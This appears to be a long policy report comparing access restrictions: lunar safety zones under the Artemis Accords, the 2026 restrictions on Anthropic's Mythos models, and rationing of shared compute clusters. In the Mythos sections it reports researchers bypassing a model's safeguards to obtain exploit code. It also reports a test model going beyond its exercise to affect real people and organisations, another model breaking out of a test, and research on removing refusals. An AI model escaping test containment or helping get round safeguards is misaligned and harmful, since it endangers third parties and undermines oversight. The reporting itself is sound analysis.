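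*The Case of Overlapping Safety Zones on the Moon* (Giannakou, Politikou and colleagues, 2023) considers overlapping zones inevitable at favourable sites on the Moon. It notes that in other fields of law, the state controlling a safety zone can usually set the terms of entry and demand information from anyone who wants to enter. An operator with those powers over the only well-lit ridge in an area would have most of an owner's control over it. That might breach Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which prohibits national appropriation by "any other means". A 1967 proposal would have barred states from building permanent installations in especially favourable locations.

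Michael Byers and Aaron Boley have said that safety zones are akin to national appropriation and would keep countries outside the Artemis Accords away from parts of the Moon. Gilbert notes in *Safety Zones for Lunar Activities under the Artemis Accords* that others dispute this reading.

The Space Review's *Imagining safety zones*, an essay written before the final text came out, breaks property into separate rights: to enter, to take resources, to manage, to exclude and to sell. It treats a right to exclude as close to appropriation, even without a right to sell. It also raises the case of a state that announces a zone for a mission that has not yet landed. If others had to honour that zone, states could reserve sites just by announcing plans to use them.

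### The reply that coordination excludes nobody

Supporters answer that a safety zone is only an area where people tell one another what they are doing. NASA describes it in terms of notification and coordination, and the Accords do not entitle an operator to refuse entry. A zone that barred access would violate the Outer Space Treaty, according to one legal analysis that Gilbert cites.

This is a good answer to the claim that every safety zone is unlawful, but it deals less well with what happens when coordination fails. Suppose the operator tells a newcomer that no landing nearby would be safe. The newcomer has a right of access, but if it ignores the warning and damages the operator's equipment, its conduct would be hard to reconcile with due regard. Few space agencies would take that risk with an expensive mission. The operator can therefore keep others away by objecting, without claiming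 a right to refuse them.

The critics overstate their case too, since the first operator to arrive would keep an advantage even without safety zones. Article IX would still protect its equipment, and a newcomer would have to guess how far away to stay. If the first operator publishes a zone and the basis for it, the newcomer can at least dispute them.

von der Dunk (2022), in *What's In A Name?*, suggests the term "safety information zone" instead. Newcomers would announce themselves, listen to the operator's suggestions and "comply with them unless you have a better plan". That would give the newcomer the last word, which the Accords do not clearly do. It would also leave the operator to bear the damage if the better plan turned out to be worse.

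### Two operators on one ridge

Suppose a ridge near the pole has a well-lit crest five kilometres long, and operator A installs solar panels one kilometre from its western end. The main danger to the panels is dust from landing craft. The Space Review mentions NASA guidance suggesting a distance of 2 kilometres for dust, so A declares a zone with that radius. The zone covers about 12.6 square kilometres, including the westernmost three kilometres of the crest.

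Operator B then sets up panels three kilometres east of A's, with a zone of the same size. Each installation is outside the other's zone, and if the hazard radius is right, B can land at its own site without harming A. The zones still overlap, because their centres are less than two radii apart. The overlap covers about 1.8 square kilometres, or 14% of each zone, and includes one kilometre of the crest.

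Operator C now wants to land in the middle of that shared kilometre, 1.5 kilometres from both installations. It has to coordinate with A and B, whose requests may conflict, and the Accords do not establish which prevails. When states draw boundaries at sea, they often start from a line halfway between them. Giannakou and colleagues reject that method for the Moon because it divides areas in which states have sovereign or exclusive rights, and no state has such rights on the Moon. The method would also fail in this case, because a craft landing 100 metres onto B's side of the line would be 1.6 kilometres from A's panels and would still cover them with dust.

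C also can't avoid the problem by moving along the ridge. A's zone covers the western three kilometres and B's the eastern three, so together they cover the whole crest. Both zones have a sound basis and a modest radius, and neither operator has acted unreasonably, but a third party can't land anywhere on the ridge without asking at least one of them.

The solution is for safety zones to restrict only the activity that causes the harm. Landing raises dust but takes only minutes, and an instrument parked a few hundred metres from A's panels may do no harm. If the terrain allows, C could land 2.5 kilometres to one side of the ridge, outside both zones, and drive up. The two operators would then have restricted landings without reserving the crest. The Space Review favours a similar approach, in which operators publish the levels of dust or radio noise they can tolerate and others calculate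 a safe distance. The vibration limit in the South Pole's Quiet Sector already works this way. But on a steep ridge with only one approach, C might have no alternative, and the two zones would exclude it in practice.

For such cases, Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Radius Framework* draws three rings around each operation to show operators where and how they need to cooperate. Operators can use this method to settle how large a zone should be, but they need another way to decide who gives way when two correctly sized zones leave no room for a third.

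Closures could add up in the same way at the invented data centre. If three of the five members each closed one of the four halls for a genuine safety test, everyone else's work would have to fit into the fourth. Checking each closure separately would not reveal the problem, so the members would also need a limit on how many halls could be closed at once.

### The reactor and the keep-out zone

A nuclear reactor on the Moon may run for years, whereas a landing takes only minutes. On July 31, 2025, Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, signed a directive to speed up work on a lunar reactor. News organisations reported it in August, and NASA Watch's *lets do nukes on the moon* (2025) published the text. The directive called for a reactor producing at least 100 kilowatts of electricity, ready to launch by the end of 2029.

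The directive noted that China and Russia had announced plans for a joint reactor by the mid-2030s. It warned that the first country to install one "could potentially declare a keep-out zone", which would significantly inhibit the American presence planned under the Artemis programme. Duffy was blunter in public that August, saying of the best part of the Moon, "We want to get there first and claim that for America," according to the American Nuclear Society's *NASA, DOE solidify collaboration on a lunar surface reactor*.

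Neither remark changes the law. The United States, China and Russia are all parties to the Outer Space Treaty, and a zone that simply kept others out would conflict with their right of free access. But according to Scientific American, a reactor could still enable a land grab. Due regard requires states to avoid interfering with sensitive equipment, so an operator could use that duty to keep others at a distance without claiming land.

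Radiation is a good reason to stay away, and a zone that ends with the operation would last as long as the reactor ran. The zone's size would depend partly on the operator's choices. Burying the reactor or adding more shielding would shrink the dangerous area but cost the operator more, while a lighter reactor with a wide zone would cost the operator less but keep others out of a larger area. The Accords tie a zone's size to the operation but do not require the operator to choose a design that needs less room.

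Critics had feared that American safety zones would shut out other countries, and in the directive the head of NASA expressed the same fear about a Chinese or Russian zone. The directive was arguing for urgency, not giving a legal opinion, and it included only one sentence of warning, about states that had never accepted the Accords. Still, the warning is evidence that a senior American official expected a zone to exclude people in practice, which is awkward for those who say that safety zones exclude nobody.

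### Five hundred metres at sea

Coastal states already have safety zones around oil platforms and other offshore installations. Under Article 60 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a zone must be reasonable and relate to what the installation does. It may extend no more than 500 metres from the installation unless international standards or the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, allow more. The state must give due notice of the zone, and all ships must respect it.

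These zones let the coastal state exclude others but give it no territory. Giannakou and colleagues explain that the state can board and seize a ship that endangers the installation, and may pursue one that has broken the law in the zone. Under Article 60, however, an installation has no territorial sea of its own and does not affect maritime boundaries. Von der Dunk notes that the surrounding waters keep their international status and that other states keep their remaining freedoms there.

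A state can keep others out of a safety zone without coming to own it, if a treaty fixes the zone's size and provides that the zone has no effect on title. Safety zones in coastal waters are an imperfect comparison for the Moon, because the coastal state already has the exclusive right to build installations there, and no state has such a right on the Moon. The deep seabed is a closer parallel, because it belongs to no state and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also allows safety zones around installations there.

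A 500-metre limit would be too small for some lunar hazards. During a landing, A's panels would need a zone with a 2-kilometre radius, which covers sixteen times the area. The limit is still useful because an operator at sea cannot exceed it on its own authority. The convention also forbids zones that would interfere with recognised sea lanes, and zones on the deep seabed may not form a belt that blocks access for shipping. A similar rule on the Moon would have stopped A and B from closing the whole ridge between them.

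Aviation offers one model of agreed zones and one of zones that states declare alone.

| Zone | Who sets it | Limit on size | What outsiders must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore safety zone | The coastal state, under a treaty | Normally 500 metres | Obey the state's safety measures |
| Flight information region over the high seas | States, by regional agreement | The agreed boundary | Follow the rules for air traffic |
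| Air defence identification zone | One state alone | None | Identify themselves and follow procedures, or risk interception |
| Artemis safety zone | The operating state alone | "Reasonable" | Notify and coordinate |

Flight information regions divide the sky among air traffic control centres. Six regions cover the North Atlantic, where states direct aircraft over the open ocean without owning any of it. Giannakou and colleagues consider these regions the best model for the Moon, because agreement in advance would prevent overlaps. Von der Dunk finds the maritime zones most comparable in size and purpose, but he also wants a treaty or something close to one.

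Air defence identification zones show how states can establish a practice without agreement. Since 1950 some 20 states have declared them, and one American zone extends more than 400 nautical miles off southern California. Other governments have protested, but the zones have survived because powerful states kept using them. Lunar safety zones are also unilateral, although they involve no threat of force. If the first few operators declare large zones and nobody objects effectively, later arrivals may find that such zones have become accepted practice.

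### The talks in 2026

Members of the Accords have discussed non-interference for several years without publishing a definition of a safety zone. At their meeting in September 2025, they considered recommendations on sharing launch dates, landing locations and the general nature of each mission, according to NASA (2025). Sharing this information would help operators avoid accidental conflicts, but it would not settle a dispute between operators who knowingly chose the same ridge.

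Ahmad Belhoul Al Falasi, an Emirati minister who took part in the members' talks, said that safety zones "could be small, could be big" and that the members needed to be much more specific. In *Artemis Accords nations grapple with how to handle emergencies and 'harmful interference'*, Jones also quotes him asking which kinds of everyday interference count as harmful.

In May 2026, representatives of 30 countries met in Lima for a workshop and a tabletop exercise that covered non-interference. They expected more than a dozen lunar landings in the following 18 months. NASA's account of the meeting (2026) mentions no agreed size limit or end date for safety zones, and no agreed rule for overlapping ones. About 40 members attended the October meeting in Antalya. Anadolu Ajansı's report on it, *77. Uluslararası Uzay Kongresi'nde "Artemis Anlaşmaları" bilgilendirme toplantısı yapıldı* (2026) ("Artemis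 Accords briefing held at the 77th International Astronautical Congress"), doesn't mention any such limits or rules either and deals mainly with space debris.

At Antalya, NASA's deputy administrator, Matt Anderson, said that Russia and China might be able to join if they came to agree with the principles, but he saw no sign of this yet. Even a precise definition from the members would therefore not commit China, which plans to land near Shackleton crater, close to the south pole, in the same area as several of the members' missions.

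## Who could test Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

Most of the operators that might declare safety zones on the Moon have yet to land there, but Anthropic and the US government have already restricted access to AI models on security grounds. Between April and November 2026, they repeatedly changed who could use Claude Mythos, a line of models that are unusually good at breaking into software.

This dispute was about access to one company's models, not a jointly owned site. The British and European testers who were left out had no shares, votes or paid-for computing time to lose. But the case is well documented, and readers can compare the reasons for each restriction with its effects.

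### A preview for selected partners

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners that could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose all of them and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

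Anthropic cited the risk that attackers could use such a model before defenders had repaired their systems. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread soon.

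It also argued that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". This reason could last indefinitely, because a government or company can always want to stay ahead, whereas the need for repairs ends when the repairs are done.

Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. It said it wanted to release comparable models once it had better safeguards, and that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such projects. On June 9, nine weeks after the first announcement, it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model publicly.

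According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic had thus narrowed its restriction on access from the whole model to the model's most dangerous uses.

### Britain had access and the EU did not

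AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its assessment the week after the announcement. The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* reports that Mythos was the only model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the findings had already led to action.

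Officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe spoke to Politico that month. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that by mid-May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company and still had no access. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with European businesses, governments and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most capable models.

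Anthropic had chosen the partners, but it may not have been free to add others. Schaefer writes that Washington opposed wider access because of security concerns.

At the start of June, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes ENISA as the first EU agency to get access. It was one of 150 new organisations in about 15 countries, according to CPO Magazine.

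The offer did not lead to testing for another three months. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides were still negotiating terms, including how far the company's access to EU systems would extend. A source told Agence Europe that secure access needed an appropriate framework first. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, but Techzine says the agency did not get Mythos 5.1, a newer version that already existed by then.

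### The June export controls

On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls, which limit the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries or to foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

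The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including the American companies that were using Mythos 5 to repair their software.

The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. If so, the order only kept foreigners from capabilities they could already get elsewhere.

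Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it listed the models it had tested and reported that the Commerce Department's AI testers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. On June 26 the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were all American, while Anthropic was still discussing its other partners, domestic and foreign, with the government.

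Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts. It also promised US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help with the tests and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had already described a shift of power from the companies to the government.

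### American testers first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to American organisations only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of testing before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to bring in more partners, at home and abroad, "as quickly as possible".

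*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, that same week. OpenAI put Astra's cybersecurity abilities in its "critical" category. British testers could therefore examine OpenAI's most dangerous model but not Anthropic's.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

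This was only a request, unlike the June order, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously because it had lost its two best models for more than two weeks that summer.

The restriction did not last long. On October 6, Anthropic let security teams apply for three levels of access to Mythos 5.1 and later models. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI models before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, noted that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. The reversal did not oblige either company to share anything.

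Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. At launch, organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access, and the public got the same model with stronger safeguards under the name Fable 5.2.

### Two reasons for one request

A senior US official told Politico that the September request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, a reason that Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. The official's second reason was that "they're American companies".

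The first reason is to protect American systems. It implies a temporary restriction, since the British could have the models once the Americans had finished. But it is unclear how British testing would endanger those systems in the meantime. A leak from AISI could endanger them, but the official is not quoted as alleging one. If American agencies only needed time to test, AISI could have worked alongside them, as it had in the weeks before Fable 5 launched.

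The timing also weakens the first reason. Once a company has launched a model, attackers can try the ordinary version, so making a friendly government's testers wait does little to stop them. The first reason still has some force because testers often need the more dangerous version without safeguards. That would justify strict conditions for handling it, and the same conditions should apply to American testers.

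The second reason is a claim of ownership, based on the companies being American. A company's nationality helps explain why the US government has authority over it, just as American law can apply to data centres that American companies run abroad, but it does not make a test in London more dangerous than one in Washington. This reason also has no natural end, because Anthropic and OpenAI will still be American after every flaw has been repaired.

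The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Fable 5 before its launch, unless the policy covered only who finished testing first. If so, British testers had been second in line for some time, and the wait only became noticeable in September.

### The case for restriction

The best argument for the original restriction is that it gives the people who maintain software time to repair it. When a model can find thousands of unknown flaws, each additional user could be an attacker, so maintainers need to act first. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that argument on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

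The repairs also helped people who were not partners. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video software FFmpeg fixed the flaws that Anthropic described publicly, and anyone who uses those programs can install the fixes. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but anyone can use it to check that the company has not changed the details when it later publishes them. The laboratory in the invented data centre could publish hashes of its test results, which would at least stop it from rewriting them before the other members saw them.

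Leak risk is a weaker argument, because Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview over an interface or through cloud services, without needing a copy of the weights. A careless partner could still leak a password or a list of unrepaired flaws. But Anthropic accepted that risk with more than 50 organisations in April and 150 more in June, and it is not clear why a government testing body would be a greater risk than a bank.

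Testers also need to be competent. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, and that AISI had a proven record while the abilities of the EU's AI Office were unknown. The Decoder makes a similar comparison. AISI has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, but it had struggled to hire specialists because of rigid pay and slow recruitment.

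Even an experienced tester can cause harm. In an AISI exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own account on August 4 and no longer enables internet access as standard.

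This is a serious argument for better containment, but it does not support a preference for American testers, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face weeks earlier. The official gave two reasons for the September request, and neither was the AISI incident.

Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, gives a less flattering explanation in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA. She argues that Anthropic could cite the risk of EU regulation to keep Mythos out of Europe, while Washington could cite national security, and that each reason made the other easier to defend. She still considers the exclusion rational, because the EU had legal authority over AI models but no testing body that companies and security agencies trusted.

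### What the excluded testers lost

Partners with early access to Mythos got a head start in defending themselves. Major American banks could search their own systems with it, while European banks could not. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks rely on, The Next Web reports. Fixing shared programs such as Linux solves only part of the problem, because it does not fix an old payment system that a single European bank runs.

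*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, asks who counts as a defender when the first places go to companies as large as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. Anthropic would reply that a flaw in these companies' products affects billions of people. That justifies starting with them, but it becomes less convincing as the list grows and still leaves out whole countries.

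The excluded governments also became more aware of their dependence. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see. CEPS describes ENISA as queuing to see threats to Europe's own infrastructure, and points out that the June order let the United States close the queue overnight. The loss may also affect governments that work with British testers, such as Norway, which has a testing agreement with the UK.

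Regulators without access also could not check what Anthropic told them. In April, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies were deciding how to handle these risks, and called for ways to let governments or third parties review the technology. As far as AISI's tests could show, Anthropic's account of the danger was largely accurate, but European officials had to learn this from a British agency.

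Restricting access to Mythos also becomes less useful over time. CMS mentions fears that models with freely downloadable weights could match Mythos within six months, and CEPS's pessimistic scenario allows 18 months. Once that happens, denying a tester access to Mythos leaves the tester less prepared without keeping the ability from anyone.

### What the EU can now demand

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of the most capable models. It can fine a developer that refuses to make a model available for an evaluation up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once these powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

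The law most clearly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market. Anthropic had not done that with Mythos Preview, and CMS thinks the company could probably have relied on an exemption for research and testing before release. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because the model was not on the market. But The Decoder points out that under EU guidelines even internal use can count if it is essential to providing a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

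The release of Fable 5 probably strengthened the Commission's position, because Europeans can buy Fable 5 and it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic could hardly argue that the model is not on the European market, though it might still dispute whether the Commission can demand a version without the safeguards.

Staffing and American law also limit a legal right to test. The AI Office needs people who can carry out the tests, and CEPS wants it to be able to assess models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. If the Commission demanded a model that a US order barred foreigners from using, the developer could not obey both. A fine would penalize the developer for refusing but would not give the Commission the model.

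ENISA began its tests within weeks of the new powers. The prospect of fines may have helped, but the offer dated from June, and the Commission credited "constructive collaboration". The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then.

Like Antarctic inspection, the Commission's power to test models does not depend on an invitation. Britain had better testers than the EU, but AISI has no such right. Developers give it models voluntarily, so it could lose access if a developer or Washington decided to withdraw it.

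### Temporary protection or priority by nationality

| Step | Who decided | Harm cited | Who was left out | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners, April | Anthropic | Attacks on software before its makers could repair it | The public and most organisations | Nine weeks, until the release of Fable 5 |
| No Mythos for EU bodies, April | Anthropic, while Washington opposed wider access | Security risks from wider access | EU institutions | About eight weeks until the offer to ENISA; about five months until it was testing |
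| Export controls, June | US Commerce Department | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | 14 days for some US organisations; 19 days for Fable 5's users |
| Mythos 5.1 and the White House request, September | Anthropic and the White House | Insecure American systems | AISI and, for Mythos 5.1, other foreign organisations | Nearly six weeks from the release of Mythos 5.1 to the reported reversal |
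| Mythos 5.2 by application, November | Anthropic | Misuse of a model with fewer safeguards | Organisations that do not qualify | No end date |

The April restriction looks most like temporary protection. Anthropic named a specific harm, gave the model to people who could reduce that harm, and narrowed the near-total exclusion after nine weeks. It favoured large American companies as partners but did not choose strictly by nationality, since AISI was testing the model from the start.

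The EU's exclusion is harder to classify. Competence is a fair reason to prefer AISI to the AI Office as a tester, but it does not explain why European banks had to wait when American banks did not. Washington's opposition suggests that nationality played some part. The later delay over ENISA's terms was at least partly ordinary negotiation.

The June controls were meant to be protective, and the government lifted them after Anthropic dealt with the weakness. But nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users. The order would have barred a British engineer at Anthropic who was repairing the safeguards, while allowing access to any American customer who wanted to break them. The early return of Mythos 5 to American organisations was also based on nationality.

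The September episode is the clearest case of priority by nationality. AISI had already tested earlier Mythos models, and the official openly gave the companies' nationality as a reason. The administration then changed its mind, with no reported change in the danger. American testers may have finished their review by then, which would make the episode a short delay of the kind the official described. Even so, the delay applied to foreigners and did not depend on any finding about the testers themselves.

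Access by application is better than either earlier arrangement if Anthropic judges applicants by their work and their security. The process could still hide a preference for one country, so outsiders would need to see the criteria and the share of foreign applicants accepted. Anthropic also still decides every application, much as the American programme approves emissions in the South Pole's Dark Sector.

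American agencies still have an advantage from the summer, even though the restrictions on AISI had reportedly ended by October. Anthropic has promised the agencies early access, staff and computing power for their tests, and they will gain experience with each new model. Although nobody took ownership of anything, AISI will be further behind than it was in September if it has to wait again.

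## Shared computing clusters and test facilities: who gets in

Testers needed a company's permission to use the Mythos model. Users of a shared cluster, a group of linked computers that can work on one task, also need time on the machines. Demand for a good cluster usually exceeds supply, so operators have to ration it even when nobody poses a danger. A safety closure therefore adds to rules that already favour some users over others.

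### How operators ration a cluster

Operators usually measure computing time in accelerator-hours, each of which is one AI chip running for one hour. A cluster of 1,000 chips supplies 24,000 accelerator-hours a day, and the operator can't save unused hours for later.

Applicants must first be eligible, for example by working at a university in the right country. Many programmes then use peer review. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a university guide to an American programme that provides free computing, describes two kinds of award. Start-up projects last up to three months, and their review takes about two weeks. Full research projects typically last a year, and reviewers consider them in monthly or quarterly rounds. The guide recommends using a start-up award to prove that the code works at scale before asking for a large one. Newcomers with no previous machine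 time would otherwise find it hard to justify their requests.

EPCC, the supercomputing centre in Edinburgh, runs a secure cluster of 24 chips with a quota that limits how much each approved project can use. The service manager and the office that governs the use of the data must both agree to change a quota, so the users who compete for the chips don't make that decision.

Some clusters give priority to users who supplied the hardware. NRP, a shared research cluster, limits use of its A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020, because many jobs on them did not need such powerful chips, according to its booking page, *Reservations*. Groups that contributed A100s keep unrestricted access. The guidelines of Harvard's Kempner Institute (2024) cover both hardware contributions and "fair share" principles. Under a typical fair-share rule, the scheduling software moves groups that have recently used a lot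 of computing time down the queue.

Classified work also requires a security clearance, which a government grants after a background check, and mostly to its own citizens. At a centre owned by five countries, a rule that all users must hold a clearance from one particular country would keep out most of the other countries' engineers without mentioning nationality.

### How a queue can exclude people without a ban

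The laboratory in the hypothetical data centre closed a hall, but it could have achieved much the same with a scheduling rule. Suppose the centre has 1,000 chips, far fewer than a real one would, which supply 168,000 accelerator-hours a week. Each of the five members wants 33,600 hours, so together they would use the whole supply. The members agree that urgent safety tests go first, and only the laboratory runs such tests.

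| Hours of urgent tests per week | Hours left for each of the other four members | Share of what each wants | Chips free on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,600 | 33,600 | 100% | 800 |
| 100,000 | 17,000 | 51% | 405 |
| 150,000 | 4,500 | 13% | 107 |
| 168,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When urgent tests take 150,000 hours a week, the other four members can still log in and submit work. But with about 107 chips free, a job that needs 500 at once can't start unless the scheduler holds chips back until enough are available. The four members submit 134,400 hours of work a week and get 18,000, so after ten weeks their backlog is 1,164,000 hours, nearly seven weeks of the whole centre's capacity.

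The laboratory may have that many tests to run, but it has no reason to economise, because urgent hours don't count against its allocation. If the members capped urgent tests at 40% of each week, each of the other four would still get 25,200 hours, three-quarters of what it wants. Alternatively, they could let the laboratory use the whole centre in an emergency and deduct the urgent hours from its later allocation.

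The members could easily detect this kind of exclusion if they could see the scheduler's records of how long each job waited. They could not detect it from the list of approved users, because nobody would have lost an account.

### A cluster reserved for safety research

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offers free computing to people who study the safety of machine learning. Its cluster has 256 A100 chips, according to the center's undated description. The center also considers other research if applicants can justify its effect on safety.

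In practice, the entry rules have been narrower than that. At one stage the center accepted new outside applicants only if they were researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, so that funder's choice of grants determined who could apply. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, a form that has since closed, stated that places were primarily for professors because capacity was limited. According to the center's *Getting Started*, the head of a research group contacts an administrator, and members receive usernames after approval. They then submit their work to a scheduler, as on other shared clusters.

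The owner of the machines therefore decides who gets in, but unlike the members shut out of the closed hall, the applicants it rejects have not paid for the chips.

Researchers can still do important work on a small cluster. Users of this one showed how to automatically bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Others found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Meta's Llama 2 refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests. An attacker could use either finding, so reserving machines for safety work doesn't guarantee that the results are safe to share.

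The cluster's 256 A100s draw at most 400 watts each, or about 102 kilowatts in total. The computing hardware at Anthropic's New Carlisle site can draw more than 10,000 times as much, and would still draw about 1,000 times as much if the cluster had ten times as many chips. Researchers can use a small cluster to study smaller models or to attack a large one through its public interface, but not to train or fully test a frontier model. A site can therefore admit every competent safety researcher and still leave them all dependent on the developers.

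### Europe's supercomputers and planned gigafactories

The European Union already shares supercomputers among its members through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys them with money from the EU and participating states. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) puts one of them, JUPITER, among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026. Under a regulation the EU adopted in January, public and private users can apply to use the supercomputers. Apart from a class of machines for industry, they are primarily for publicly funded research, public services and innovation by smaller companies.

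The same regulation sets rules for "AI gigafactories", much larger sites for developing and running AI models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) gives a guide figure of more than 100,000 advanced chips per site, compared with 25,000 in the largest existing "AI Factory". It estimates that each site will cost €3–5 billion.

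None of the EU's planned AI gigafactories exists yet. EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven on July 30, 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 chips each and three at least 100,000. The advertised investment is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy machine time jointly, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. In November, EuroHPC extended one deadline so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists February 4, 2027 as the last closing date.

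The EU can pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure, either as an investment or by buying machine time in advance. Participating states must at least match its contribution. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest and all the running costs. The EU and the states receive machine time in proportion to what they paid. If the EU and the states as a group each paid 17% for a site with 100,000 chips, each would get the equivalent of 17,000 chips, or about 149 million accelerator-hours a year. The consortium would keep about two-thirds of the capacity.

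Part of the EU's time must go to EU-funded research projects, which get guaranteed availability and priority in the queue. EuroHPC's governing board can write special rules for strategic or security projects. The regulation sets aside no time for testing whether AI models are dangerous, though the board could probably do so under those rules. The board must also step in if some types of user get far too little of the EU's time compared with their demand. Each year the organisation that runs the site must submit an audit of how that time was used, and the EU's Court of Justice can decide disputes over the agreement to host the site.

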